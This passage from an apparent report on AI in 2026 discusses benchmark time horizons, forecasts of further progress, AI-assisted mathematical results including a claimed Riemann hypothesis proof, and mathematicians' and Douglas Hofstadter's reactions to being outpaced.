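This gives a 50% chance of success on a 16-hour task and 80% on a 4-hour task. The chance reaches 99% only for tasks of about ten minutes, and nobody can check that last figure yet. METR estimates that measuring 99% reliability would take around 300 highly varied tasks in each range of task lengths, almost all of them free of errors. If errors made 2% of the tasks impossible, every model's measured 99% horizon would be zero.

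A system that succeeds half the time can be very useful to a programmer who reviews everything and keeps only the good results, but not to a hospital that passes the output straight to patients. Some people think AI matches humans and others think it is nowhere near, perhaps because they have these different users in mind.

The companies' internal figures show a similar gap. In its November update to *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

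In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam calculates from such data that systems reach 80% reliability only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolations from benchmarks give task lengths 33 to 41 times as long, and he says the gap has been widening.

Part of this gap comes from how METR measures time. It uses the time a generally skilled programmer needs, and an expert in the relevant field may be up to ten times faster. Much of the rest probably arises because real work often has vague instructions and no ready-made scoring program. Naam's evidence is good reason to doubt that a benchmark horizon is the length of job an AI can take over. It is weaker evidence that progress has been slow, since success on OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months.

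Judgement seems to be harder for AI systems than engineering. In METR's November update, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results. Two cases can't establish much, and newer models might do better, but both cases fit OpenAI's figures, in which agents are best at well-defined work.

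### Does a high score show human-like thinking?

Mitchell objects on a more basic level that a high score doesn't show that a system thinks as people do. According to Quanta Magazine, she calls AI an "alien intelligence" because it relies on non-human mechanisms. In her March 2026 interview with Riley, she said people cope with new situations by using analogies and "world models", internal pictures of how things work that let them predict what will happen. She didn't think language models had that capacity yet.

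ARC-AGI-3 tests something close to it, and Astra's results are evidence against her view, at least for simple worlds. ARC Prize found that Astra turned the games' mechanics into logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking objects and planning moves. One of its notes recorded the turn number, the player's position, and that the player was facing west and carrying nothing. This looks very much like a world model, although the games are far simpler than a kitchen or a street.

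In a 2026 comment in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks argued that current language models already have human-level general intelligence. They say this requires breadth and competence, but not perfection or human-like thinking. Like Turing, they see no good reason to hold machines to a different standard from people.

An achievement still counts when the mechanism behind it is unfamiliar, but Mitchell's point matters for predicting how a system will do on untested tasks. As with chess, a skill that would be good evidence of other abilities in a person may not be good evidence of them in a machine. Mowshowitz found that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often fails to work out what the user wants, so tests have to cover both abilities.

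### Whether progress will continue

The latest evidence suggests that progress has sped up. METR spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on November 5. It estimated that Anthropic's models' scores on an index the company built from many benchmarks had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the extra speed by October 2026. 80% of the 0.9 increase is about 0.7, so AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast as before.

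There are several reasons for caution:

- Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders largely have to trust METR's judgement.
- When METR repeated the calculation with other assumptions about the difficulty of test questions, the answer ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report.
- The index mostly covers tasks that are easy to check, and growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes.
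- Naam points out that much of the acceleration in Anthropic's public models came from catching up with the leaders. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that increased spending and other inputs appear to explain much of it.

Epoch's own index fits the catching-up explanation. It tracks the best score from any company, and Epoch reported in September 2026 that the index had grown at a fairly steady 14 points a year over the previous two years. But METR also saw unreleased Anthropic models, so an acceleration might have appeared in METR's data before it was visible publicly.

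In September 2026, LeCun called large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, mainly because he thinks text contains too little information about how the physical world behaves. In a 2022 interview, he claimed that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn from text that pushing a table also moves the object on it. Language models soon got this example right. But saying what happens to an object on a table is much easier than driving through a busy street, so the failure of his example does not refute his broader claim.

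LeCun has also argued that small errors must add up. If each word has a 0.1% chance of sending an answer irretrievably wrong, a 5,000-word answer has less than a 1% chance of being right (0.999^5000). The arithmetic is correct, but the argument assumes that a system can never notice and repair a mistake. Reasoning models often do, and a proof checker can force them to. People have used such a system to produce a correct proof of 17 million lines, which they could not have done if the calculation applied to it.

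Marcus argues that neural networks do well on cases that resemble their training examples and fail unpredictably on others. His remedy is to combine them with symbolic programs, which follow explicit rules. His essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* came out in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT, and has held up poorly as a prediction of what people would be able to do with deep learning. His remedy has held up better, since much of the recent progress comes from models that write and run code or send proofs to a checker. In one harness, Astra wrote a maze solver for one of the ARC games and later added a program that predicted how the guards would move. Marcus can fairly call this the sort of hybrid he recommended. But if developers can supply the missing part, his diagnosis no longer gives much reason to expect a long delay. He remains unconvinced, and in May 2026 he published a post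 titled *Misplaced panic over AI progress*.

To his credit, Marcus said in advance what would change his mind. In 2022 he offered Musk a bet on five tasks and agreed to concede if AI could do three of them by 2029:

- explain what is going on in a film
- answer questions about a novel
- work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen
- reliably write more than 10,000 lines of code without bugs
- turn ordinary mathematical proofs into a form that a program can check

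The last of these now looks within reach, while the cook still seems some way off.

Optimists have made bad predictions too. *AI 2027*, a widely read 2025 scenario, predicted that systems would be doing months-long programming tasks by now. Naam calculates that this overstates the length of real research tasks by a factor of more than 100, although *AI 2027* had warned that benchmark times and real ones might differ a lot. A steady trend in horizons may also stop being very informative. METR notes that all the tasks in one of its collections are self-contained, whereas most jobs that take people months require collaboration.

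### Forecasts and what they forecast

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, listed the problems with forecasting from time horizons in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). The group admitted that nobody knows what horizon a system would need to replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. In November, mainly because of METR's report, it moved its forecasts much earlier in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

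The table compares its forecasts with those of Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter predictions, and of an expert panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed in April and May. The Metaculus and panel dates are medians.

| Source | What has to happen | When |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures, November 2026 | A company would rather use only AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027 |
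| AI Futures, November 2026 | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes several tests, including a Turing test, a school mathematics exam and a video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes a harder set, including a two-hour Turing test and assembling a model car | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | AI does better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

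AI Futures assumes that nobody deliberately slows development. The institute's experts put the chance of reaching their milestone before 2100 at 80%, and a separate group of forecasters with excellent records gave a median of 2047.

Definitions explain some of the spread. Metaculus users give dates four years apart for two versions of "general AI", and only the later one requires a robot. But definitions don't explain the largest disagreement. Automating all white-collar work and outperforming top professionals in every non-physical occupation are nearly the same achievement, yet AI Futures thinks there is a fair chance of it before 2028, while the institute's experts expect it around 2050. The experts answered before Astra and METR's report, which might account for some of the difference. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating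 progress.

The AI Futures forecasts are unstable, however. Eli Lifland's median date for the superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027 within three months, and his most important new evidence was a report whose key data he could not see. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of such a system in 2027 a little below 50%. He also thinks some people treat full superintelligence in 2027 as expected when it is only possible. Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board, sees a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster will kill very large numbers of people or a government will be overthrown. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes the view that an overthrow could come that soon as an outlier even among people who work on AI risk.

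The shortest forecasts also assume that an AI able to do AI research would quickly build systems able to do everything else. But AI could become skilled at research before it gains broader abilities, and it might still lack the judgement that METR's staff found missing. The time needed to build those broader systems would then depend on whether faster research can produce that judgement.

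## What AI did in mathematics in 2026

A high benchmark score may come from leaked answers, but an open problem in mathematics has no known answer to leak, and solving one adds to what people know. During 2026, AI systems went from proving small results that mathematicians had kept private to helping prove the Riemann hypothesis.

### From private questions to famous conjectures

In February, eleven mathematicians, including the Fields medallist Martin Hairer, published ten questions from their own research under the title *First Proof*. They had already proved the answers, each in about five pages or less, but had never posted them. They kept the proofs encrypted for about a week so that anyone could try an AI system on the questions.

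Each company arranged its own grading. OpenAI judged that five of its model's ten attempts were probably correct. It had at first counted a sixth, but later decided that one was wrong. Google DeepMind had outside experts assess its Aletheia system's answers, and a majority accepted six, though the experts disagreed about one of the six. Both systems could therefore do pieces of work that research mathematicians needed, but a person had chosen each piece and knew it could be done.

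In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which Paul Erdős proposed in 1946. Suppose someone marks n points on a sheet of paper and counts the pairs exactly 1 cm apart. In a square grid with 1 cm spacing, almost every point has four neighbours at that distance, which makes about 2n pairs. Erdős found grids that give slightly more pairs and conjectured that no arrangement could do much better than those, but the model found arrangements that do. Understanding AI describes the result as autonomous and quotes the Princeton mathematician Noga Alon, who called the question "arguably the best known problem" in discrete geometry.

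In July, a mathematician at Anthropic announced on X that Claude Fable had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in higher dimensions. The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. It says that if a map's Jacobian determinant, which measures how much the map stretches areas or volumes near each point, is a constant other than zero, then another polynomial map undoes it. For example, the map that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y) has determinant 1 everywhere, and the map that sends (u, v) to (u − v², v) undoes it.

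A counterexample has to send two different points to the same place, so it has no inverse. Readers can check one by computing the determinant and substituting the two points, without trusting whoever found it. A counterexample in three or more variables doesn't settle the two-variable case.

People who hear about successes like these usually don't hear how many other problems the system failed on or how much the computing cost. Epoch AI corrected for this in a trial that gave AI systems a fixed budget to work on 68 open Erdős problems. The best system solved two, or about 3%. At that rate, a company that quietly tried 300 similar problems could expect about nine solutions to announce. The rate may be quite different for other problems or larger budgets, and readers can't work it out from a list of successes alone.

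### Fluids and a quarrel over credit

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water move. One of the seven Millennium Prize problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million, is whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can "blow up". This means roughly that some quantity, such as the fluid's speed, becomes infinite within a finite time. In a forced version of the problem, the mathematician can also choose an outside force that pushes the fluid, which makes it easier to prove that a blow-up can happen.

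In September, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University published proofs of forced blow-up for three related sets of equations, including the three-dimensional Euler equations, which describe a fluid without internal friction. They had checked all three proofs in Lean. They also believed they had a proof for a version of Navier–Stokes with weakened friction, but Lean had not finished checking it. On the day they published, OpenAI announced that a group of AI agents had settled the Navier–Stokes problem with forcing.

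The basic strategy behind Alpöge and Buckmaster's results came from Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, not from a language model. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had already spent several years constructing forced blow-ups.

The dispute was about how the two companies' researchers had treated each other. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Buckmaster alleged that the OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck had pressed him to drop Alpöge as a co-author because Alpöge worked at Anthropic. Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory". Lean can't settle a disagreement like this, because a formal proof doesn't record who thought of which step.

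On October 6, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by the unreleased model behind its Navier–Stokes result. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (October 2026) that they included a theorem about where the zeta function has no zeros. Another manuscript proved a special case of the Hodge conjecture, which is also a prize problem. Many came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the results without them could contain errors. A specialist can take months to referee one difficult paper, so a formal proof can let others rely on a result much sooner.

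### How the Riemann hypothesis fell

The zeta function takes complex numbers as inputs and has well-understood zeros at the negative even integers. The Riemann hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. Those other zeros determine how far the primes deviate from their expected frequency. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and the standard estimate is about 38,000 too high. If the hypothesis is true, the error at that point can't exceed about 1.1 million. A zero with real part 0.6 would cause much larger errors somewhere further along the number line.

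In August, Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of Claude had failed to resolve the hypothesis but had found a new result about the zeta function while trying. Claude offered to write up the result and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Alpöge and his colleague Ralph Furman then examined the work, and another employee and Claude produced a Lean proof. Scientific American reported that mathematicians were impressed, but that the hypothesis was no closer to being solved.

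The argument that succeeded in November builds on Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. To limit the number of solutions to an equation, Stepanov built a second polynomial that is zero many times over at every solution. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if it is zero ten times over at each solution, there are at most 100 solutions. Mathematicians detect repeated zeros by taking derivatives, and whole numbers don't have derivatives, so nobody knew how to apply the method to the primes.

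The new proof uses divisibility as a substitute. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, a Czech report, explains that a central idea is to construct objects whose high divisibility conflicts with a limit on their size. As a toy example, a whole number between 0 and a million that is divisible by 2^20 (1,048,576) has to be 0.

The proof builds its objects with long chains of "theta lifts", transformations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift corresponds to one repeated zero in Stepanov's argument. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's note that Claude suggested the chains needed to be as long as the square root of the range of numbers under study, so for numbers up to a million a chain would have about 1,000 lifts.

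*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), a guide to the code, shows how the rest fits together:

1. The chains, along with other tools from number theory, give an upper limit on certain sums over the primes.
2. A zero with a real part above 1/2 would push those sums past the limit, so there are no such zeros.
3. The zeros that matter come in mirror images around 1/2, so a zero at 0.4 would require another at 0.6. There are therefore none below 1/2 either.

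The first step contains nearly all the difficulty.

### Who supplied the ideas

Alpöge says he chose the direction. He had been combining two ideas, one of which was already new, in a simplified setting, and he guided the work to a similar situation for the real problem. Claude then supplied the crucial steps and "far outpaced" him near the end. According to Hindustan Times, he acknowledged in a footnote that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his description of them, drawn from a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense".

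Nobody outside the project can confirm this division of labour as they can confirm the proof. Alpöge works for the company that sells Claude, and he announced the result the day after its shares began trading. He called the timing "horrible" and said a cynical reading of it was false. Still, his admission that he doesn't fully understand his own proof is more believable because it is embarrassing for a mathematician.

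Alpöge was also an exceptional collaborator. According to the Hindustan Times article *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*, he finished at the top of his class at Harvard, earned a doctorate at Princeton, and said after his first degree that his dream was to solve the Riemann hypothesis. The article uses the term "centaur science" for discoveries that neither a person nor a machine could have made alone.

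Claude's failure in August is some evidence that Alpöge's guidance mattered. But the version of Claude he used in November may have been better, and OpenAI's work also contributed something. The timeline in his note begins on October 6, when OpenAI announced a result related to Stepanov's method. It ends 41 days later, on November 16, with the generalised form of the hypothesis.

Few people expected a proof so soon. Mowshowitz shows that users of the forecasting site Metaculus were predicting a date in the 2040s as recently as July, and 2035 just before the announcement. Terence Tao, perhaps the most famous living mathematician, had suggested in October that people and AI together might find a proof by 2050.

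Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, says it was reasonable to ask after the earlier successes whether AI was solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it. He thinks that suspicion doesn't apply to the Riemann hypothesis, because people had named it in advance as a warning sign. He is right that nobody chose this problem after seeing the solution. But one success on a problem named in advance isn't enough to estimate the success rate on others, which can be low, as Epoch's 2 out of 68 shows.

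### What the checks cover

Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains why using software to check a proof that other software wrote isn't circular. Language models are statistical, while Lean's kernel, the small piece of code that checks proofs, is strictly logical. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and they are unlikely to have made the same mistake in all of them.

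Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) adds that two of the checking programs, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof. The checkers worked on an inert copy of Alpöge's proof, in case the original files contained malicious code.

The organisations behind Lean and Mathlib certified the classical Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge's code also proves the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe the primes in sequences such as 7, 17, 27, 37. The generalised version may matter more to mathematicians, who have proved many theorems that assume it.

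In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) describes checking both versions himself on the University of Waterloo's computers. All 175,187 files compiled, and the theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. A second, independently written kernel found no errors in the 1,484,729 declarations (separate pieces of code) on which the theorems depend. He also explains why the formal statements match what mathematicians mean by the two hypotheses.

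| Claim | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Classical Riemann hypothesis | The Lean and Mathlib organisations have certified the statement and the proof |
| Generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions | Rubinstein and others have checked it by machine and found no errors, but the organisations' certificate doesn't cover it |
| An extension to some other zeta functions, which the company Axiom Math announced on November 29 | The code compiles, but it assumes three outside theorems, and people still need to confirm that it states them correctly |
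| Extended Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge expects the method to reach it |

The speed of the checking is also new. Alpöge's proof had its certificate within a day. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, another mathematician, Alessandro Masullo, released a 940-page manuscript with a different possible proof of the hypothesis. He says it is far from ready and has a number of problems. Although the manuscript is much shorter than Alpöge's proof, specialists would need to read it to find out whether those problems can be fixed.

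Some early reports said a written version of Alpöge's proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. He later said the figure was a joke and apologised for it. The 17 million lines of code are real, but most of them were unnecessary. "The Lean is full of garbage obviously, but compiles," he wrote, according to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*.

Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to produce two shorter versions. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that one has about 300,000 lines and is meant to be readable, and the other has about 76,000. Rubinstein and Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran further checks and got good results.

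Mathematicians have had more trouble turning the code into an argument that people can follow. Andrew Granville of the University of Montreal called Alpöge's four-page note messy and said Alpöge should have explained the proof better before releasing it, according to Omni's *AI-chefen*, a Swedish report. Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems, but it reduces the hypothesis to thirteen other statements and proves none of them outright. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation but also leaves the main arithmetic estimate unproved. Two other versions, of 1,155 and 1,687 pages, go through the argument step by step. AI did much of the work on them, and no independent person had reviewed either in full by the end of November.

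The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems* (2018) don't allow direct submissions. To qualify, a mathematician must publish the solution in a qualifying outlet, wait at least two years, and have it accepted by the mathematical community. Alpöge had not yet published a conventional paper, so the institute couldn't pay him before the end of 2028, even if it decided that a proof found with AI was eligible. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, has nevertheless called the result "an announcement of historic significance", International Business Times reports.

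### Theories and questions

People had posed all the famous problems that AI helped to solve in 2026. Yu Deng, a professor at the University of Chicago who won a Fields Medal in July, expects something like this division of labour to continue. He told a press conference that mathematicians would come up with new theories and frameworks, while AI worked out some of the technical details. As AI got better, he added, "we'll redefine what are technical details".

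Many mathematicians were already working roughly this way when Understanding AI interviewed them in July. Vasiliy Neckrasov, a graduate student who pays $200 a month for OpenAI's Codex, said that even when he asks it to prove something, he already has a picture of the project and the methods in his head. Alonso Castillo-Ramirez used ChatGPT to construct an example that would have been very hard to find otherwise, but the example was only one part of a larger project.

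Tsimerman expects AI to become "robustly superhuman at what professional mathematicians currently do" very soon. He answers the general doubt about AI's ability to build theories by arguing that sceptics have already been wrong, first about mathematics and then about research.

That record is a good reason to distrust anyone who is sure what AI's limits are. It is weaker evidence that AI has no limits, because success at theory-building is harder to check than success at the earlier skills. Developers can train a model on proofs because a program can check whether they are valid, but no program can judge whether a definition will be fruitful, and even people may need decades to find out. Évariste Galois laid the foundations of group theory around 1830, but his main papers did not appear in print until 1846, and mathematicians took longer still to see how much they could do with his ideas.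 Nobody could have been sure by December 2026 whether a theory that an AI system invented that November was equally important.

Greg Burnham, who works on AI benchmarks at Epoch, thought in the summer that the evidence didn't settle whether AI would hit a ceiling and never produce fundamentally new ideas, or become capable of them with further training. He also thought mathematicians were too inclined to comment on what AI could do at the time and ignore where it was heading.

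The Riemann proof supports Burnham's warning about the direction of progress, but it doesn't settle the question about theories. Its main ingredients, including Stepanov's method and theta lifts, already existed, and a person chose where to combine them. But if Alpöge's account is accurate, Claude supplied ideas that hardly anyone would have called technical details a month earlier. Deng could widen the term to include them, but if he did that every time, no machine achievement could count against his prediction.

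There is even less evidence about whether AI can ask good questions. Claude's result in August is weak evidence that it can, since nobody had asked for that theorem and mathematicians found it interesting, but it was a by-product of work on a problem that a person had set. Mathematicians could test this ability without waiting decades. They could mix questions from AI systems and colleagues, hide the sources, and ask specialists which ones they would spend a year on.

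## Researchers who say they feel diminished

Mathematicians began to publish their feelings about AI well before the Riemann proof. In July 2026 a young mathematician wrote that he was going through a spiritual crisis, and in October a Fields medallist said that OpenAI had "annihilated" his field of research. Hofstadter had already said in 2023, when AI was still poor at research mathematics, that it made him feel "diminished". He had been publishing his expectations of machines since the 1970s, so it is fairly clear which of them proved wrong and how he reacted.

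### Rigid machines and a mazurka

When Hofstadter learned how computers worked, around 1960, one typing error could ruin a whole program. He saw AI as the art of making rigid systems act as if they were fluid, and he expected it to take hundreds of years. He never thought it impossible, since he regarded the brain as a lump of matter that obeys physical laws, and he saw Searle and Dreyfus as opponents. But he assumed that a machine with full human intelligence would have to be about as complex as a brain.

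This assumption let him dismiss Deep Blue, even though the machine had proved his prediction about chess wrong. He wrote that Deep Blue had shown chess to be more mechanical than people realised, as earlier computers had done for calculation, and that he didn't feel threatened. In a 2013 profile in *The Atlantic*, excerpted in Longreads' *the man who would teach machines to think*, he asked, "Deep Blue plays very good chess—so what?" He wanted AI to explain how people think, and the match had revealed nothing about how Kasparov saw the board.

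Douglas Hofstadter speculated in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* that no program would write beautiful music until it had emotions as complex as a person's, and he later said he would have staked his life on it. Then the composer David Cope wrote EMI, a program that imitated the styles of famous composers. Hofstadter played one of its mazurkas "in the style of Chopin" on his own piano, and it troubled him deeply. At the Eastman School of Music, he had a pianist play a little-known Chopin mazurka and one by EMI. Many of the music theory and composition staff took EMI's for the real Chopin. About half would have been wrong if they had all guessed, so the vote doesn't show that EMI was as good as Chopin, but it does suggest that experts could not easily tell the two apart.

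In May 2014 Hofstadter spoke to about 20 AI engineers at Google, several of whom had gone into the field because of his book. Melanie Mitchell, his former student, attended and opens her book *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans* (2019) with the scene. "I am terrified. Terrified," he told them. The engineers looked mystified. Several expected human-level AI within about 30 years, and the prospect didn't frighten them. Hofstadter's longer remarks in the chapter come from a later interview with Mitchell, but she writes that they capture what he said at the meeting.

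Douglas Hofstadter told Melanie Mitchell that he feared AI for two reasons. Machines might turn people into "relics" within his children's lifetime, though he was very sceptical of such forecasts. The mind might also prove too easy to copy. If a small chip could trivialise a mind like Chopin's or Bach's, he said, "it would destroy my sense of what humanity is about". Mitchell thought this second fear was the real source of his terror.

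### What he said in 2023

Early language models reassured Hofstadter. In a 2022 essay for *The Economist*, *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*, he called GPT-3 "cluelessly clueless", meaning that it had no idea that it had no idea what it was saying. One of its answers was that a grain of salt would break the Andromeda galaxy into an infinite number of parts.

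A year later, in a video interview with Amy Jo Kim published in June 2023, he said he now thought that machines might soon be far more intelligent than people, perhaps in five years and perhaps in twenty. Humans would then understand them as little as cockroaches understand humans. He described the models as networks in which signals travel in only one direction, and said he would never have expected such networks to think deeply. (A model does take its own output back in before it produces the next word, so the process contains a loop, but a much simpler one than he had in mind.) He said the human mind was perhaps less mysterious than he had imagined when he wrote his books.

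He also said that this made him feel "diminished" and "extremely inferior", like a flawed structure compared with systems that have perhaps a million times his knowledge. People, he said, forget things, confuse things and contradict themselves. He did not want to say that they deserved to be eclipsed, but "it almost feels that way". Two weeks later, David Brooks quoted him in *The New York Times* as saying, "Almost every moment of every day, I'm jittery."

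These remarks contain at least four separate thoughts:

| Strand | His words | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| A collapsed theory of mind | "my belief systems collapsing" | Whether language models think in anything like the way people do |
| An unfavourable comparison | "extremely inferior" | Which abilities he compares, and how much they matter |
| Fear for humanity | "left in the dust" | What more capable machines would do, and who would control them |
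| A deserved eclipse | "rightly so, because we're so imperfect and so fallible" | Whether more able beings have a better claim to the future |

A person can have any of these thoughts without the others. Aaronson also grew up on *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, and he now wants to discard its idea that intelligence needs self-reference, along with phlogiston and the belief that the sun goes round the earth. He writes about this quite cheerfully, perhaps because it was not his own life's work. The engineers at Google expected machines to match people and felt no dread. Someone could also dread the machines intensely and still think that people deserve to survive them, as most people who fear AI presumably do.

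Hofstadter's most hesitant suggestion was that humans may deserve to be eclipsed. It is the only moral judgement among his four thoughts, and it doesn't follow from the other three. People who discover that their minds are simpler and slower than they believed have learned something about how their minds work, but that alone is no reason to think they should make way for faster ones.

### Relief and fear since then

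Hofstadter's public statements are not entirely consistent. In July 2023, within weeks of the interview, he wrote in *The Atlantic* that language models "glibly and slickly rehash words and phrases". He expressed the same view in a letter to a reader who had written to him about signs of consciousness in chatbots. Marcus reprinted the letter, with Hofstadter's permission, in *Are LLMs starting to become sentient?* Hofstadter had received dozens of such emails, full of excited talk about recursion, and he found the chatbots' contributions "empty and flat". He told the reader that being an "I" is about having experiences in the physical world, including joy, curiosity and a fear of death.

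Finding today's chatbots empty is consistent with fearing their successors. In the 2023 interview, Hofstadter said that the systems still made too many mistakes for anyone to call them more intelligent than people. But he also said he felt inferior to the existing systems, so some tension remains.

In *Hofstadter on Strange Loops, Beauty, Free Will, AI, God, Utopia and Gaza* (Horgan, 2025), Hofstadter said that AI still scared him, and compared humanity to a driver who enters thick fog and steps on the accelerator for fun. In about 1993 he had written an essay called "Who will be we, in 2493?", on whether people should count intelligent machines as their descendants. A few years later he changed the date in the title to 2093, and by 2025 he was wondering about 2033.

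He also told Horgan that cognitive science was now only a small part of what he did, and called beauty the supreme goal in his life. He had composed about 40 piano pieces, was working on a second book of his visual art, and was doing a lot of salsa dancing at what he called a "very amateurish level". AI doesn't seem to have stopped him from making things or enjoying an activity he isn't good at, whatever it has done to his opinion of his own mind.

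Hofstadter returned to the question in May 2026 with a brief article for a Royal Society journal, "Is there an 'I' in AI?". Norton quotes it at length in *Strange Recursive Loops Versus Natural Recursive Spirals*, an essay she wrote with the help of AI. By her account, Hofstadter argues that words have meaning when they behave like the things they refer to, that thinking is then going on behind the words, and that wherever there is thinking there is a conscious "I". The last step is disputed. Hofstadter sees no sharp line at any of these steps, so he grants that what today's models say already has meaning, "albeit only to a limited degree, so far". He suspects that a machine with a real "I" could exist by 2033.

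The paper also dwells on blunders. A model gave sensible advice on how to stack a book, a laptop, nine eggs, a bottle and a nail, then claimed that the nail's sharp tip would stop it rolling off. Mitchell had tested another model, which proposed balancing a full glass of water on a marshmallow. Hofstadter writes that such mistakes revive his doubts about whether language models have concepts at all, and that "having this doubt is a huge relief to me".

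Unlike Turing's "Heads in the Sand" objectors, who believed what they hoped, Hofstadter hopes that the machines don't really think but mostly can't believe it. That makes him a more credible witness to their abilities than someone with a product to sell. It doesn't make the date he predicts more reliable, because fear can distort a forecast as easily as hope can.

### When a machine solves your own problem

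In 2000 Timothy Gowers, who had won a Fields Medal two years earlier, predicted a golden age in which computers would do the boring parts of mathematics. He thought it would probably be short, because during the century computers would become good enough at proving theorems to transform research completely. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that GPT-5.6 Pro has since solved, on two occasions and at its first attempt, a problem on which he had already spent considerable time. In *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration*, a blog post of July 2026, Gowers wrote that it was strange and not very pleasant "to have the rug pulled out from under my feet", although he was glad to see the problems solved.

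The same thing happened to many mathematicians at once on October 6, when OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts covering around 372 problems. Hugo Duminil-Copin, who won a Fields Medal in 2022 for work on probability and statistical physics, cried so hard that night that he woke his daughter, according to Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026). "They have annihilated my field of research," he told the journalist Derek Thompson. Jagran Josh's *‘Annihilated My Research Area’* reports that the manuscripts included 16 questions he had long been working on. He explained on the mathematics blog Proofs and Prompts that OpenAI had solved every major open problem he had ever mentioned in public, even in a grant proposal. He had expected a few of them to be solved eventually.

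Matt Zaremsky had spent four years on the Boone–Higman conjecture, a problem in algebra, and his group had been making about one breakthrough a year. He compared the experience to slowly uncovering a dinosaur skeleton, only for a trillion-dollar company to dynamite the site, hand over the bones and drive away. Alain Valette of the University of Neuchâtel felt stabbed in the back because the questions that had guided 46 years of his career were gone.

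Much of this distress is anger at a company. Duminil-Copin said that OpenAI "wanted to prove they could massacre us", and the Association for Human Mathematics, which called for a boycott, described the release as a demonstration of power. Zaremsky would still have lost the race if a rival group had solved his conjecture, but mathematicians are used to that, and the winners would probably have explained how they did it at the next conference. A gentler release might therefore have removed some of the distress, though hardly the part that comes from having nothing left to work on. Roberts writes in *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* that some of the papers were later corrected or withdrawn, so a few of the problems may be open again.

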